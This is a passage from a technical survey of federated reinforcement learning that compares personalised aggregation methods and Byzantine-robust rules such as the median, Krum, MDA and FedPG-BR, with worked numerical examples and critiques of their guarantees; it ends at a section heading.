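However, the theorem cannot be right as stated, because it sets upper limits on the step sizes but no lower ones. If both step sizes are almost zero, the features hardly change and their error stays near its starting value, yet the bound falls to about 1/(m+2)² of that value. A correct version would need a minimum step size. The missing minimum matters for the speedup, which Xiong and colleagues obtain by making the features' initial step size shrink faster than N^(−2/3) as agents join.

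The first experiment used a 4 × 12 grid with a cliff, in which three agents evaluated three different policies. One agent's estimates converged after 50 episodes, compared with more than 150 when it learned alone. Plain averaging pulled all three agents towards the same values. With six shared features, each agent had to fit only six weights of its own instead of 48 cell values. But six features can represent any three value functions exactly by storing each function as a feature, so the experiment doesn't show that a few features can serve many agents.

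In a second, more informative experiment, ten agents used Q-learning with neural networks to learn to balance poles of different lengths, from 0.38 to 0.74. Sharing features earned more reward than methods with a single policy, and reached the maximum reward sooner than two other personalised methods. However, the published comparison shows only one randomly chosen agent, and the theorem does not cover Q-learning.

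Sharing features can save samples only if the agents' value functions are combinations of the same few features, with d well below N. A new agent also has to learn its own weights, so the method helps it little until it has data.

### Matching the scale of observations

In *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, Pang, Ni and Zhong (2025) keep only the normalization of inputs local. Suppose two robots need the same behaviour, but one's readings vary by about 0.1 and the other's by about 1. Without normalization, the first robot needs a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 1 to produce outputs of similar size. Averaging the weights gives 5.5, which makes the first robot respond about half as strongly as it should and the second more than five times as strongly as it should.

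As a remedy, each agent tracks the mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² of its own observations and gives the policy (x − μᵢ)/σᵢ instead of the raw reading x. The server still averages all policy parameters equally, but the agents do not share μᵢ and σᵢ. Pang and colleagues show that sharing these statistics makes matters worse. If one agent's readings centre on 0 and another's on 10, both with variance 1, the averaged statistics are a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. The normalised readings then centre on −5 and 5 instead of 0.

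Pang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated bodies, each with three variants of the body. Agents learned faster and ended with higher rewards than under plain federated training.

Local normalisation helps when the meaning of an agent's reading depends on where it falls in that agent's usual range, but it can hurt when the absolute value matters. If a reading of 10 means that a wall is ten metres away, the two agents above would pass that same distance to the shared policy as 10 and as 0.

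### More weight for agents that are still improving

An operator may still want one policy to install on any robot. *Beyond Easy Clients* keeps the single policy and changes the weights in the average. A robot in an empty room soon learns all it can there, but equal averaging gives its updates the same weight as those of a robot that is still learning among obstacles. Weighting agents by their reward gives the robot in the empty room even more weight, because rewards are highest where the task is easiest.

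The proposed rule, FedDIA, has each agent test the shared policy in its own environment before local training and test its updated policy afterwards. Let bᵢ and aᵢ be the average rewards in the two tests. The server rescales the agents' improvements, max(0, aᵢ − bᵢ), so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and calls the result Iᵢ. It rescales the starting rewards bᵢ in the same way and subtracts the result from 1 to get the difficulty Dᵢ. With the settings of the main experiments, agent i's weight is

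$$w_i=\frac{e^{I_i(1+D_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{I_j(1+D_j)}}.$$

Difficulty affects an agent's weight only if the agent has improved. The exponent lies between 0 and 2, so no agent's weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another's.

The experiments used eight simulated robots that had to reach a goal without a map. Four trained in an empty arena, two among 20 randomly placed pillars and two in a fixed grid of 25 pillars. After 60 rounds, the researchers tested each shared policy in those three settings and in two new ones. They then repeated the experiment with a defect that made one of the two grid robots take random actions during training. The table gives mean success rates over three runs.

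| Aggregation rule | All robots sound | One robot defective |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 68.7% | 55.0% |
| Equal average, with a penalty for local drift (FedProx) | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| Weighted by reward | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Weighted by improvement and difficulty (FedDIA) | 75.5% | 75.6% |

FedDIA's advantage was largest in the pillar grid, the hardest task, where it succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the equal average. It also succeeded more often in two layouts that no robot had trained in, by 61.6% to 49.4% in a warehouse and 74.8% to 61.3% in a living space.

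A robot that trained alone among random pillars had a success rate of 68.8%, as good as the equally weighted average of eight robots, but its rate fell below 40% in the warehouse and the living space. Joining the federation with equal weights therefore helped mainly with unfamiliar obstacles.

The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weaker. In a smaller experiment with four robots, the success rate was 29.6% with improvement alone and 36.4% with the full rule, but it fell to 22.4% when the bonus was made 25% larger. Success rates for the same setting had a standard deviation of 2 to 13 percentage points between runs, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the bonus adds.

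Reweighting can't resolve a true conflict like the one in the payment example, because any set of weights still produces a single policy. The navigation robots conflict less because their sensors show each one its surroundings, a clue the two-door robots lack, so one policy can respond differently to open space and to pillars.

### Progress measured against an agent's own past

Language models are in a similar position to the navigation robots, because the question tells the model which task it faces. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FGRPO*, adapt a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, to a federation. An agent generates several answers to each question and gives each a reward r, here 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage,

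$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

Because each advantage is relative to other answers to the same question, similar advantages can represent very different amounts of progress. The server therefore compares each agent's average reward Rᵢ in the current round with φᵢ, a running average of the rewards it reported earlier:

$$h_i=\frac{R_i-\varphi_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{h_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}}.$$

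Here σᵢ measures how much agent i's reward usually fluctuates and is kept between 0.05 and 0.2. The temperature τ falls from 2.5 to 1.5 during training, so the weights gradually become more selective.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 11 billion parameters, with five agents that held very different mixes of questions. They compared FGRPO with FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, which corrects drift. FGRPO had the highest overall accuracy in all eight comparisons. It beat the best alternative by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points on a set of reasoning problems and by 1.0 to 2.4 points on geometry questions. The smallest gain, 41.9% against 41.2%, was within the variation between runs.

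*Beyond Easy Clients* objects to comparing each agent with its own past, because each then has a different starting point. In its navigation experiment, an earlier rule of this kind scored 56.3%, well below equal averaging, and its weights became more equal as the agents' progress slowed. Dividing by σᵢ only partly offsets this slowdown, because σᵢ cannot fall below 0.05. Late in training, an agent whose reward rises by 0.01 gets at most 14% more weight than one whose reward stays the same.

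The convergence theorem for FGRPO does not explain its gains either. The theorem guarantees that the average squared gradient falls towards a floor, which is proportional to

$$e^{2h_{\max}/\tau_{\min}},$$

where h_max is the largest possible size of hᵢ and τ_min is the final temperature. The factor is smallest, at 1, when the weights are equal. With h_max = 5 and τ_min = 1.5, it is nearly 800. The case for these weights therefore rests on the experiments.

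### Planning for the worst environment

For a car or a robot, a bad result in even one environment may be unacceptable. Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, look for the policy with the best result in the worst environment of a set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi;P),$$

where J(π; P) is the expected discounted reward of π under transition probabilities P. The set should contain every agent's environment and plausible variations on them. To construct it, Hwang and Hong start from the average transition probabilities and let an adversary replace a share ρ of them. With probability ρ, the adversary chooses the next state from those that can follow the current one.

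Their algorithm, FedRQ, builds this caution into each agent's local Q-learning step:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)Q_i(s,a)+\eta\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_i}\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')+\gamma\rho\,\min_{s'}\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big].$$

The last term is the value of the worst state that can come next. It lowers the value of any state next to a dangerous one, so the policy learns to stay further away. The term is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't directly favour the more careful action there. The server averages the Q-tables with equal weights, and setting ρ = 0 gives QAvg.

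With H local steps between averages, Hwang and Hong prove that the error after t steps is at most

$$\frac{16\gamma(H-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3(t+H)}.$$

For γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the bound takes about 130,000 steps to fall to 1, on a scale where values can reach 10. Like the analysis of QAvg, the proof uses exact transition probabilities, so it does not give a sample complexity.

The agents must share the same rewards, and each state must have the same possible next states in every environment. Covering all the agents' environments with a ρ below 1 also requires each action to have the same possible next states for every agent, which rules out the two-door robots.

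Even when a suitable ρ exists, the set can be much too pessimistic. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time for one agent and 50% for another, so 70% on average. The first agent's failure rate is 10%, a third of the average, so the set includes its environment only if ρ is at least 2/3. The set then also contains an environment where the action succeeds only 23% of the time, well below the second agent's 50%.

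This can make the policy worse for every agent. Suppose that success leads to a state worth 1 and failure to a state worth 0, while the alternative pays 0.3 immediately and then leads to the state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, trying the action is worth 0.81 to the first agent and 0.45 to the second. FedRQ estimates its value as 0.21, so it chooses the alternative. A smaller ρ would avoid this mistake but would no longer cover both agents. Choosing ρ well also requires knowing how far the agents' transition probabilities differ, which the agents do not report.

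Finding the worst next state is impractical when there are too many states to list, so the neural-network versions of FedRQ estimate its value from samples. They count an error 99 times as heavily when a sampled value is below the estimate as when it is above. This works well when bad next states are common but less well when they are rare. If the next state is worth 0 in 1% of samples and 1 in the rest, the estimate settles at 0.5 instead of 0. Hwang and Hong report that the neural-network versions consistently outperformed the corresponding versions of QAvg on standard control tasks with altered gravity, wind or body parts.

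FedRQ still maximises expected reward within the worst environment. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) points out that methods based on expected reward can hide rare bad outcomes that matter for safety.

### When agents report their own progress

FedDIA and FGRPO both set weights from rewards that the agents report themselves, but neither paper tests an agent that falsifies its reports. The defective robot in the navigation experiment acted at random but reported its results accurately, so its lack of progress could lower its weight.

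A dishonest agent could claim that the shared policy did very badly in its environment and that local training helped a lot. Under FedDIA, its exponent would be 2. If its claimed improvement were large enough, rescaling would push every honest agent's improvement close to 0. One corrupted agent out of eight could therefore get 51% of the weight, although the corruption fraction α is only 12.5%. In a federation of 100 agents, it could get about 7% instead of 1%.

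FGRPO is vulnerable to a sudden jump in reported reward. Suppose one of five agents has reported only wrong answers so far and then claims a perfect score, while the others report no change. Its h is at least 1/0.2 = 5, which late in training gives it at least 88% of the weight. The running average closes most of the gap by the next round, so this extra weight fades quickly, but one bad round was enough to stop the cleaning robots in the first section from learning.

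A corrupted agent can do damage even without misreporting its rewards. FedDIA gives each of eight agents at least 1.9% of the weight and does not limit the size of the parameters an agent sends. PFedTD-Rep, personalised normalisation and FedRQ give all agents equal weight when averaging what they share, so they have the same weakness as the plain average. An agent's local model weights offer little protection, because it cannot recover a good value estimate from features that no longer distinguish between states.

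The server cannot easily check the reported rewards either, because each agent measures them in an environment that only that agent can access. For language models, the server may be able to test a contribution on its own questions, as a later section explains. In robot navigation, an honest robot in an unusually hard building would also report a poor start followed by a large improvement.

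## Rules for combining updates when some are corrupted

Under a robust aggregation rule, the server compares the agents' updates with one another and ignores their claims about their own progress. In the first section's example, nine robots reported 1 and one reported −100, and the median was still 1. Honest reports rarely agree so closely, and the rules differ mainly in how they handle this disagreement.

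Suppose seven robots (N = 7) estimate a policy gradient with a single parameter, and two of them (f = 2) are corrupted. The honest robots report 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4. A good rule should return something close to their mean, 1.03, which the server would use if it could identify the corrupted robots. The corrupted robots both send −10, which lowers the plain average of all seven reports to −2.12.

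### Rules that work on one coordinate at a time

Each agent's update is a vector with d coordinates, one for each policy parameter or Q-table entry. The simplest rules combine the N agents' values for each coordinate separately.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the list and takes the middle value. The sorted reports are −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4, so the median is 0.9.

The trimmed mean drops the f smallest and the f largest values and averages the other N − 2f. Here it drops both −10s, but also 1.15 and 1.4, because corrupted values can be at either end. The average of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 is 0.87.

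The mean around the median (MeaMed) averages the N − f values closest to the median. Here the median is 0.9, and the five values closest to it are the honest ones, so their mean is 1.03.

### Rules that compare whole updates

An update can look ordinary in every coordinate and still be unusual as a whole. If honest agents report (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), a false report of (1, 3) is within the honest range in both coordinates but off the line through the honest reports. Some rules therefore use the distances between whole vectors.

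The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. A distant report pulls on it no harder than a nearby one, because moving the point by a small step changes each distance by at most that step. For a single coordinate, it is the ordinary median, here 0.9. The server has to approximate it when there are more coordinates, because no formula exists.

Krum scores each report by the sum of the squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the report with the lowest score unchanged. With three neighbours each, the report of 0.9 scores 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.25² = 0.1125 and the report of 1.0 scores 0.1225, so Krum returns 0.9. The two reports of −10 are identical, but the other two neighbours counted in each one's score are more than 10 away, so both score above 200.

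Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, analyse a variant called Krum\* that counts one more neighbour. This raises the number of corrupted agents the rule can tolerate from just under (N − 2)/2 to just under N/2. In the example, Krum\* would return 1.0.

Minimum-diameter averaging, or MDA, compares every set of N − f reports and averages the set with the smallest diameter. A set's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its members. Reports from seven robots form 21 sets of five. The honest set has a diameter of 0.7 and every other set contains a −10, so MDA averages the honest set and returns 1.03.

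The server does not need to know f to use the median or the geometric median. The other rules require f, although Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* that an upper bound is enough, with a weaker guarantee. Underestimating f is dangerous. If the server assumed one corrupted robot instead of two, the trimmed mean would keep a −10 and return −1.25. If it assumed three, the trimmed mean would become the median.

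### Corruption that looks ordinary

Now suppose both corrupted robots send 0.75, which is within the honest range. The table's last column gives the largest error, relative to 1.03, that any two false reports could cause when combined with these five honest ones.

| Rule | Both send −10 | Both send 0.75 | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.12 | 0.95 | unlimited |
| Median, geometric median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
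| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| MeaMed | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| MDA | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

When both false reports are 0.75, the plain average does better than every robust rule. The false reports form a tight group with the lowest honest ones, so MDA keeps 0.7, 0.75, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.0 and discards the honest reports of 1.15 and 1.4. Krum returns a false report because the two are identical and so are each other's nearest neighbours.

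MDA and MeaMed recovered the exact honest mean when the false reports were absurd, but did worse than the median when the false reports were plausible. An attacker who knows the rule can do even more damage. If both corrupted robots send a value just above 0.3, their reports and the three lowest honest ones have a diameter just below 0.7. MDA then selects that set instead of the honest one and returns about 0.64.

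A robust rule limits the worst-case error, but it may have a larger error than the plain average when the corruption is mild. In this example the difference is small. When the corrupted value is 0.75, the median is off by 0.13 and the plain average by 0.08, but when it is −10, the plain average is off by 3.15.

### Median of means

Robust rules can also fail when every agent is honest. Suppose 1,000 cleaning robots each estimate the policy gradient from a single run, as in the first section, and each cleans with probability 0.4. A robot reports 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 if it cleaned and 0 if it waited. The mean is about 0.96, but roughly 600 of the reports are 0, so the median is 0. A server that uses the median therefore leaves the policy unchanged, and the same thing happens in the next round, even if more robots are added.

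Median of means avoids this problem by averaging before it takes the median. The server divides the reports into P equal buckets, averages each bucket, and returns the median of the P averages. With 50 buckets of 20 robots, a typical bucket contains eight robots that cleaned, so its average is 0.96, and the median of the averages will be close to that.

One corrupted agent can affect only one bucket, so honest buckets are in the majority if P is greater than 2f. The 50 buckets could therefore tolerate 24 corrupted robots. Each bucket also needs at least two reports, or the rule is just the ordinary median. With f = 2, the rule needs at least five buckets and ten robots, so the seven robots above are too few.

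More buckets tolerate more corruption, but each contains fewer reports, so its average is noisier. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, use about 8f + 37 log(2/δ) buckets, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. They prove that the error is then at most

$$c\,B\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt{\alpha}\right),$$

where B measures how widely honest reports scatter and c is a constant. The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as agents join. The second comes from the buckets needed to outvote the corrupted agents. With 8f buckets, each contains N/(8f) = 1/(8α) reports, so its average has a typical error of about B√(8α), however large the federation is.

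The guarantee applies to large federations with little corruption. It requires at least 8f buckets of at least two reports each, so N must be at least 16f and α can be at most 1/16. For 95% confidence in a single number, the formula requires 135 buckets, and therefore 270 agents, even when none is corrupted.

### One measure for every rule

The seven-robot table depends on one particular set of honest reports. To compare rules in general, Farhadkhani and colleagues call a rule F an (f, λ)-resilient averaging rule if, for any N updates x₁, …, x_N and any set G of N − f of them,

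$$\Big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_N)-\bar{x}_G\Big\|\;\le\;\lambda\,\max_{i,j\in G}\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

where x̄_G is the mean of the updates in G. If G is the honest set, the condition says that the output lies within λ times the largest distance between two honest updates from their mean. The server does not know which set is honest, so the condition has to hold for every set of that size.

In particular, if all honest agents send the same update, the rule must return exactly that update. Some plausible rules fail this test. For example, comparative gradient elimination discards the f longest updates and averages the rest. If five honest robots report 1 and two corrupted ones report 0, it discards two of the 1s and returns 0.6.

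There is also a limit to how small λ can be. Suppose that five robots report 0 and two report 1. If the five are the honest ones, any rule must return 0. But the honest robots may instead be the two that reported 1 and three of the others. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 here too. The honest mean is now 0.4 and the largest distance between two honest reports is 1, so λ must be at least 0.4. The same argument gives a lower bound of f/(N − f) for any N and f.

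The next table gives the values of λ and the computational complexity that Ganesh and colleagues list, with λ calculated for 100 agents, 10 of them corrupted. Δ is the smaller of √d and 2√(N − f). The table omits median of means because its guarantee holds with high probability, not for every possible set of updates.

| Rule | λ | λ when d = 1 | λ when d = 10,000 | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
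| MDA | 2f/(N−f) | 0.22 | 0.22 | NP-hard |
| Trimmed mean | Δf/(N−f) | 0.11 | 2.1 | dN |
| MeaMed | 2Δf/(N−f) | 0.22 | 4.2 | dN |
| Median | ΔN/(2(N−f)) | 0.56 | 10.5 | dN |
| Geometric median | 1 + (N−f)/√(N(N−2f)) | 2.0 | 2.0 | dN log³(N/ε) |
| Krum\* | 1 + √((N−f)/(N−2f)) | 2.1 | 2.1 | dN² |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(N−f) | 0.11 | 0.11 | |

The running times leave out constant factors, and for the geometric median, ε is the relative error allowed in the total distance. A rule with a running time of dN takes about as long as a plain average. Krum\* computes the distance between every pair of updates, or 4,950 distances for 100 agents.

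MDA takes much more computation than the other rules. With 100 agents, 10 of them corrupted, the obvious method checks every set of 90 agents, or about 17 trillion sets. At a million sets per second, one round would take 200 days. Computing MDA is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids this kind of rapid growth in computation in general. With ten agents and three corrupted there are only 120 sets, so MDA is practical for small federations, and Farhadkhani and colleagues ran it only where the number of sets was manageable.

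A rule's λ bounds its error for the worst possible honest reports, which may not be the ones the server receives. With the seven robots, the median's largest error was smaller than the trimmed mean's, even though the median has a larger λ. The median does worse if the honest reports are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. Two very low false reports would then pull the median to 0 but the trimmed mean only to 0.33.

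The values of λ are also upper bounds, and some are loose. The median and the geometric median are the same rule in one dimension, but the table lists 0.56 for the median and 2.0 for the geometric median, so the difference must come from the proofs.

The first three rules in the table average what remains after filtering. When f = 0, they filter nothing out, so they return the plain mean and λ is 0. The other three have a positive λ even when f = 0. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that this is because rules based on a median lose the noise reduction that averaging provides. That is true in the worst case, as in the example of the 1,000 cleaning robots. But the median keeps most of that noise reduction when the noise is bell-shaped. Its typical error is then only about 25% larger than the mean's and shrinks at the same rate as agents are added.

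### Honest scatter sets the damage

The definition of λ lets corrupted agents send anything, but the error it allows depends only on how far apart the honest updates are, so an attacker gains nothing by sending −10 million instead of −10. If the seven robots' honest reports were ten times closer to their mean, every entry in the last column of the first table would be ten times smaller, except the entry for the plain average.

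Agents can therefore weaken an attack without identifying the attacker, for example by using larger batches of trajectories. Farhadkhani and colleagues reduce noise without collecting extra data in each round. Each agent sends its momentum, a running average of its own gradient estimates:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t.$$

If the policy hardly changes, setting β = 0.99 reduces the noise in each report about fourteenfold. But the average includes gradients from older policies, which may no longer point in the right direction. A larger β brings honest agents' reports closer together but moves them all further from the current gradient, so the analysis uses a β that balances the two errors.

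Larger batches and momentum cannot remove the scatter that comes from differences between environments. In supervised learning, this scatter limits how small a gradient any algorithm can guarantee, as Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let G² be the largest value, over all parameter settings, of the average squared distance between an honest agent's gradient and the honest mean. No algorithm can then guarantee a squared gradient length below the order of αG², however much data it uses. With α = 0.1 and G = 1, for example, the smallest gradient length that can be guaranteed is about 0.3, ignoring constants.

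### How dimension changes the ranking

With a single coordinate, the trimmed mean has the best λ in the table and matches the lower bound exactly. With 10,000 coordinates, MDA has by far the best λ, and the trimmed mean is slightly worse than the geometric median and Krum\*. MDA becomes better than the trimmed mean once d exceeds 4, where √d = 2.

The trimmed mean, MeaMed and the median limit the error in each coordinate to a multiple of the honest range in that coordinate. These ranges, combined over all coordinates, can be much larger than the largest distance between two honest updates, and the factor Δ is an upper bound on the ratio. Suppose 100 honest agents send updates with 100 coordinates, and agent i reports 1 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. The honest range is 1 in every coordinate, so the vector of ranges has length √100 = 10. But any two updates differ in only two coordinates,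 so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. A guarantee based on the ranges is therefore about seven times weaker when restated in terms of the largest distance. Δ stops growing once the number of coordinates, d, reaches 4(N − f), because only N − f honest agents can supply the extreme values.

Allouah and colleagues use a different measure of scatter, and with it the dimension disappears. Their definition of (f, κ)-robustness requires

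$$\Big\|F(x_1,\dots,x_N)-\bar{x}_G\Big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\|x_i-\bar{x}_G\|^2.$$

A rule that satisfies the condition in each coordinate also satisfies it for the whole vector with the same κ, because the squared distances on both sides of the inequality add up across coordinates. With 10 corrupted agents out of 100, and leaving out constants, κ is 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for both kinds of median. The lower bound is 0.125. By this measure, the trimmed mean is close to the best possible in any dimension, and it takes little computation.

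The average squared distance of the updates from their mean is never more than half the square of the largest distance between any two updates, so a rule with a given κ also has a λ of at most √(κ/2). For the trimmed mean and the median, λ therefore cannot keep growing with Δ. Much of the change in rank in the table comes from how the bounds were derived.

The trimmed mean's λ can still be larger in many dimensions than in one. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, and in each one a different random ten of the 90 honest agents report 1, while all other agents, including the corrupted ones, report 0. The trimmed mean discards every 1 and returns 0 in every coordinate, although the honest mean is 0.11. The total error is 11, and the largest distance between honest agents is about 46, so λ for the trimmed mean is at least 0.24. That is more than twice its value in one dimension and slightly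 above MDA's 0.22, but far below the 2.1 in the table.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a step that the server can add before any of these rules. In nearest-neighbour mixing, it replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself. The cost is of order dN², like Krum's, and the step changes κ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{N-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

This is a clear gain when few agents are corrupted. Once α reaches 1/9, the first factor is at least 1, so the bound no longer shows an improvement, although mixing still helped in image-classification tests with 4 of 17 agents corrupted. Applied to the seven robots, mixing makes the median behave like MDA. The median's result improves from 0.90 to 1.03 when the corrupted robots send −10, but worsens to 0.82 when they send 0.75.

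## Filtering policy gradients at the server

A server can replace the average in the policy gradient update with any of these rules without changing the rest of the method. Agents still gather trajectories and send gradient estimates, and the policy can still be a neural network that outputs continuous actions, such as joint torques. The server only has to keep its step close to the one that the honest agents' estimates would have given, and it doesn't have to identify the corrupted agents to do so.

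A robust aggregation rule limits the damage from corrupted agents to a multiple of the spread among honest agents' gradient estimates, but policy gradient estimates vary widely. Halving their typical error takes four times as many trajectories. The main filtering methods therefore combine a robust rule with variance reduction, which reuses earlier estimates so that a few new trajectories are enough for an accurate gradient.

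### How FedPG-BR filters reports

Fan and colleagues proposed the first such method, FedPG-BR, in 2021. Its filter relies on a bound, σ, on the distance between the true gradient and the estimate from any single trajectory. For the cleaning robot at θ = 0, σ is 1, because a single run gives an estimate of 2 or 0 and the true gradient is 1. An average of estimates from several trajectories also lies within σ of the true gradient, so reports from two honest agents can be at most 2σ apart.

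The server first selects as candidates all reports within 2σ of more than half of the reports. It averages the candidates and takes the candidate closest to that average as the centre. It then discards every report more than 2σ from the centre and averages the rest.

Before it uses this wide filter, the server tries a narrower one. If each agent averages B trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ every honest report lies within σ√(V/B) of the truth, where V = 2 log(2N/δ). The narrow filter works the same way as the wide one, but with a cut-off of 2σ√(V/B). If fewer than (1 − α)N reports pass it, the server uses the wide filter instead.

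For ten cleaning robots with 100 runs each and δ = 0.01, the narrow cut-off is 0.78. The server would discard a report of −100, but it could keep a false report of 0.3 when the true value is 1. With 10,000 runs each, the cut-off would be 0.078, and the server would also discard the report of 0.3.

Fan and colleagues claim that the wide filter never discards an honest report and that every report it keeps is within 3σ of the truth. The first claim is not quite right. Suppose σ = 1, the true gradient is 0, six honest agents report 1 and a seventh reports −1. If three corrupted agents report 1.2, 3 and 3, all ten reports are candidates and their average is 1.22. The centre is then the false report of 1.2, so the server discards the honest −1 and keeps both 3s. A cut-off of 4σ in the last step would keep every honest report but would also let in false reports up to 7σ from the truth. Fan and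 colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Khanduri and colleagues that uses these larger distances. The larger distances change the constants in the guarantee but not how it depends on N, α and ε.

### The server's own trajectories

The filtered average, μ, estimates the gradient at the policy θ₀ that the server sent out. The server takes several steps before it contacts the agents again, and after the first step μ is out of date. At each step, it therefore samples b trajectories with its current policy θ and estimates how much the gradient has changed since θ₀:

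$$v=\mu+\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta)-\omega(\tau_j)\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\big],\qquad \omega(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau\mid\theta_0)}{p(\tau\mid\theta)}.$$

Here g(τ | θ) is the gradient estimate from trajectory τ, and p(τ | θ) is the probability of that trajectory under θ. The importance weight ω corrects for sampling the trajectory under θ instead of θ₀.

Suppose the cleaning robot's probability of cleaning has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. In a run where it cleans, the two estimates are 1.6 and 2, and the weight is 0.5/0.6, so the bracket equals −0.067. In a run where it waits, the bracket is 0. The average is −0.04, which equals the change in the true gradient, from 1 to 0.96. A fresh estimate from the same run would be 1.6 if the robot cleans and 0 if it waits, which is 24 times as noisy as the bracket.

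The number of server steps in a round is random, with an average of B/b. The server therefore samples about B trajectories per round, as many as each agent does.

### What FedPG-BR guarantees

After m rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most, leaving out constants,

$$\frac{1}{m\,B^{1/3}}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NB}+\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2V}{B}.$$

The first term is what remains of the starting error, the second is honest noise and the third is the effect of corruption. To bring the sum down to ε, the batch size B must be about 1/(Nε) + α²/ε, and the number of rounds about 1/(εB^(1/3)). Each agent then samples mB trajectories in total, which comes to

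$$\frac{1}{N^{2/3}\varepsilon^{5/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}}.$$

A single agent needs about 1/ε² trajectories with the plain policy gradient and 1/ε^(5/3) with variance reduction. If no agent is corrupted, each of ten agents needs 4.6 times fewer trajectories than one agent alone, and each of 1,000 agents needs 100 times fewer.

The corruption term does not shrink as more agents join, and its constant is large. Before simplification, the second term, from honest noise, has a factor of 8, and the third, from corruption, has a factor of 96. The theorem also requires δ to be at most 1/(5NB), which makes V about 37 for 100 agents with 1,000 trajectories each. At these values, a single corrupted agent adds more than four times as much to the bound as the noise from all the honest agents.

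### Tests with three corrupted agents in ten

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a simulated two-legged body run (HalfCheetah). Each agent's batch held about 16 trajectories in CartPole, 32 in LunarLander and 48 in HalfCheetah, and they ran each experiment ten times. When no agents were corrupted, three agents learned faster than one, and ten learned faster than three.

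In the main tests, three of ten agents were corrupted. Depending on the test, they sent random vectors, took random actions while collecting data, or sent the true gradient reversed and multiplied by 2.5. The reversed gradients nearly cancel the honest ones in a plain average, because (7 − 3 × 2.5)/10 = −0.05. On HalfCheetah, plain averaging did worse than a single agent in all three cases, and did not learn at all when the corrupted agents acted at random. FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest agents.

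It also withstood corrupted agents that coordinated to stay just inside the filter. These agents had to estimate the true gradient and σ from their own three reports, so they were weaker than the attacker the theory allows. Fang and colleagues found attacks that succeeded against robust rules when the agents train a single policy, as a later section describes.

The tests also used a tighter filter than the theorem permits. Fan and colleagues set δ to 0.6, although for HalfCheetah the theorem requires at most about 0.0004. The narrow cut-off was therefore about 0.76σ instead of at least 1.34σ. This makes it harder for false reports to pass, but honest reports are no longer assured of passing.

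### Objections to FedPG-BR

Ganesh and colleagues object that FedPG-BR's speedup is only N^(2/3), even when every agent is honest, and that its theorem guarantees only a small gradient. After the bad round in the first section, the cleaning robot almost never cleaned, yet its squared gradient was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. That policy would satisfy FedPG-BR's guarantee for any ε above that value.

They also point out that the theorem assumes a bound on the variance of the importance weights, which nobody can verify in practice. Weights multiply over a trajectory, so small differences between policies compound. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new one chooses the first action with probability 0.6. The variance of the weight is 0.04 for one decision but about 700 million for 500 decisions, the length of a full CartPole run.

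Jordan, Fan and colleagues criticise the use of σ as a strict limit on the noise in every trajectory. Fan and colleagues' other assumptions imply such a limit, but it is far too loose to be useful. For runs of 500 steps with γ = 0.995, the general bound on the length of a gradient estimate is 100,000 times the product of the largest reward and the largest gradient of the log-policy. In the HalfCheetah tests, the server estimated σ as 0.9. If the estimate of σ is too low, the filter discards honest reports, and if it is too high, the filter lets false ones through.

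Finally, FedPG-BR needs a server that can act in the environment. Ganesh and colleagues worry that this could leak private data, although a server that samples its own copy of the environment does not see the agents' trajectories. The practical difficulty of giving the server an environment seems more serious. In Fan and colleagues' example of hospitals with too few admissions, the server would need about as many patients of its own as each hospital has.

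### ByzPG and an agreement among agents

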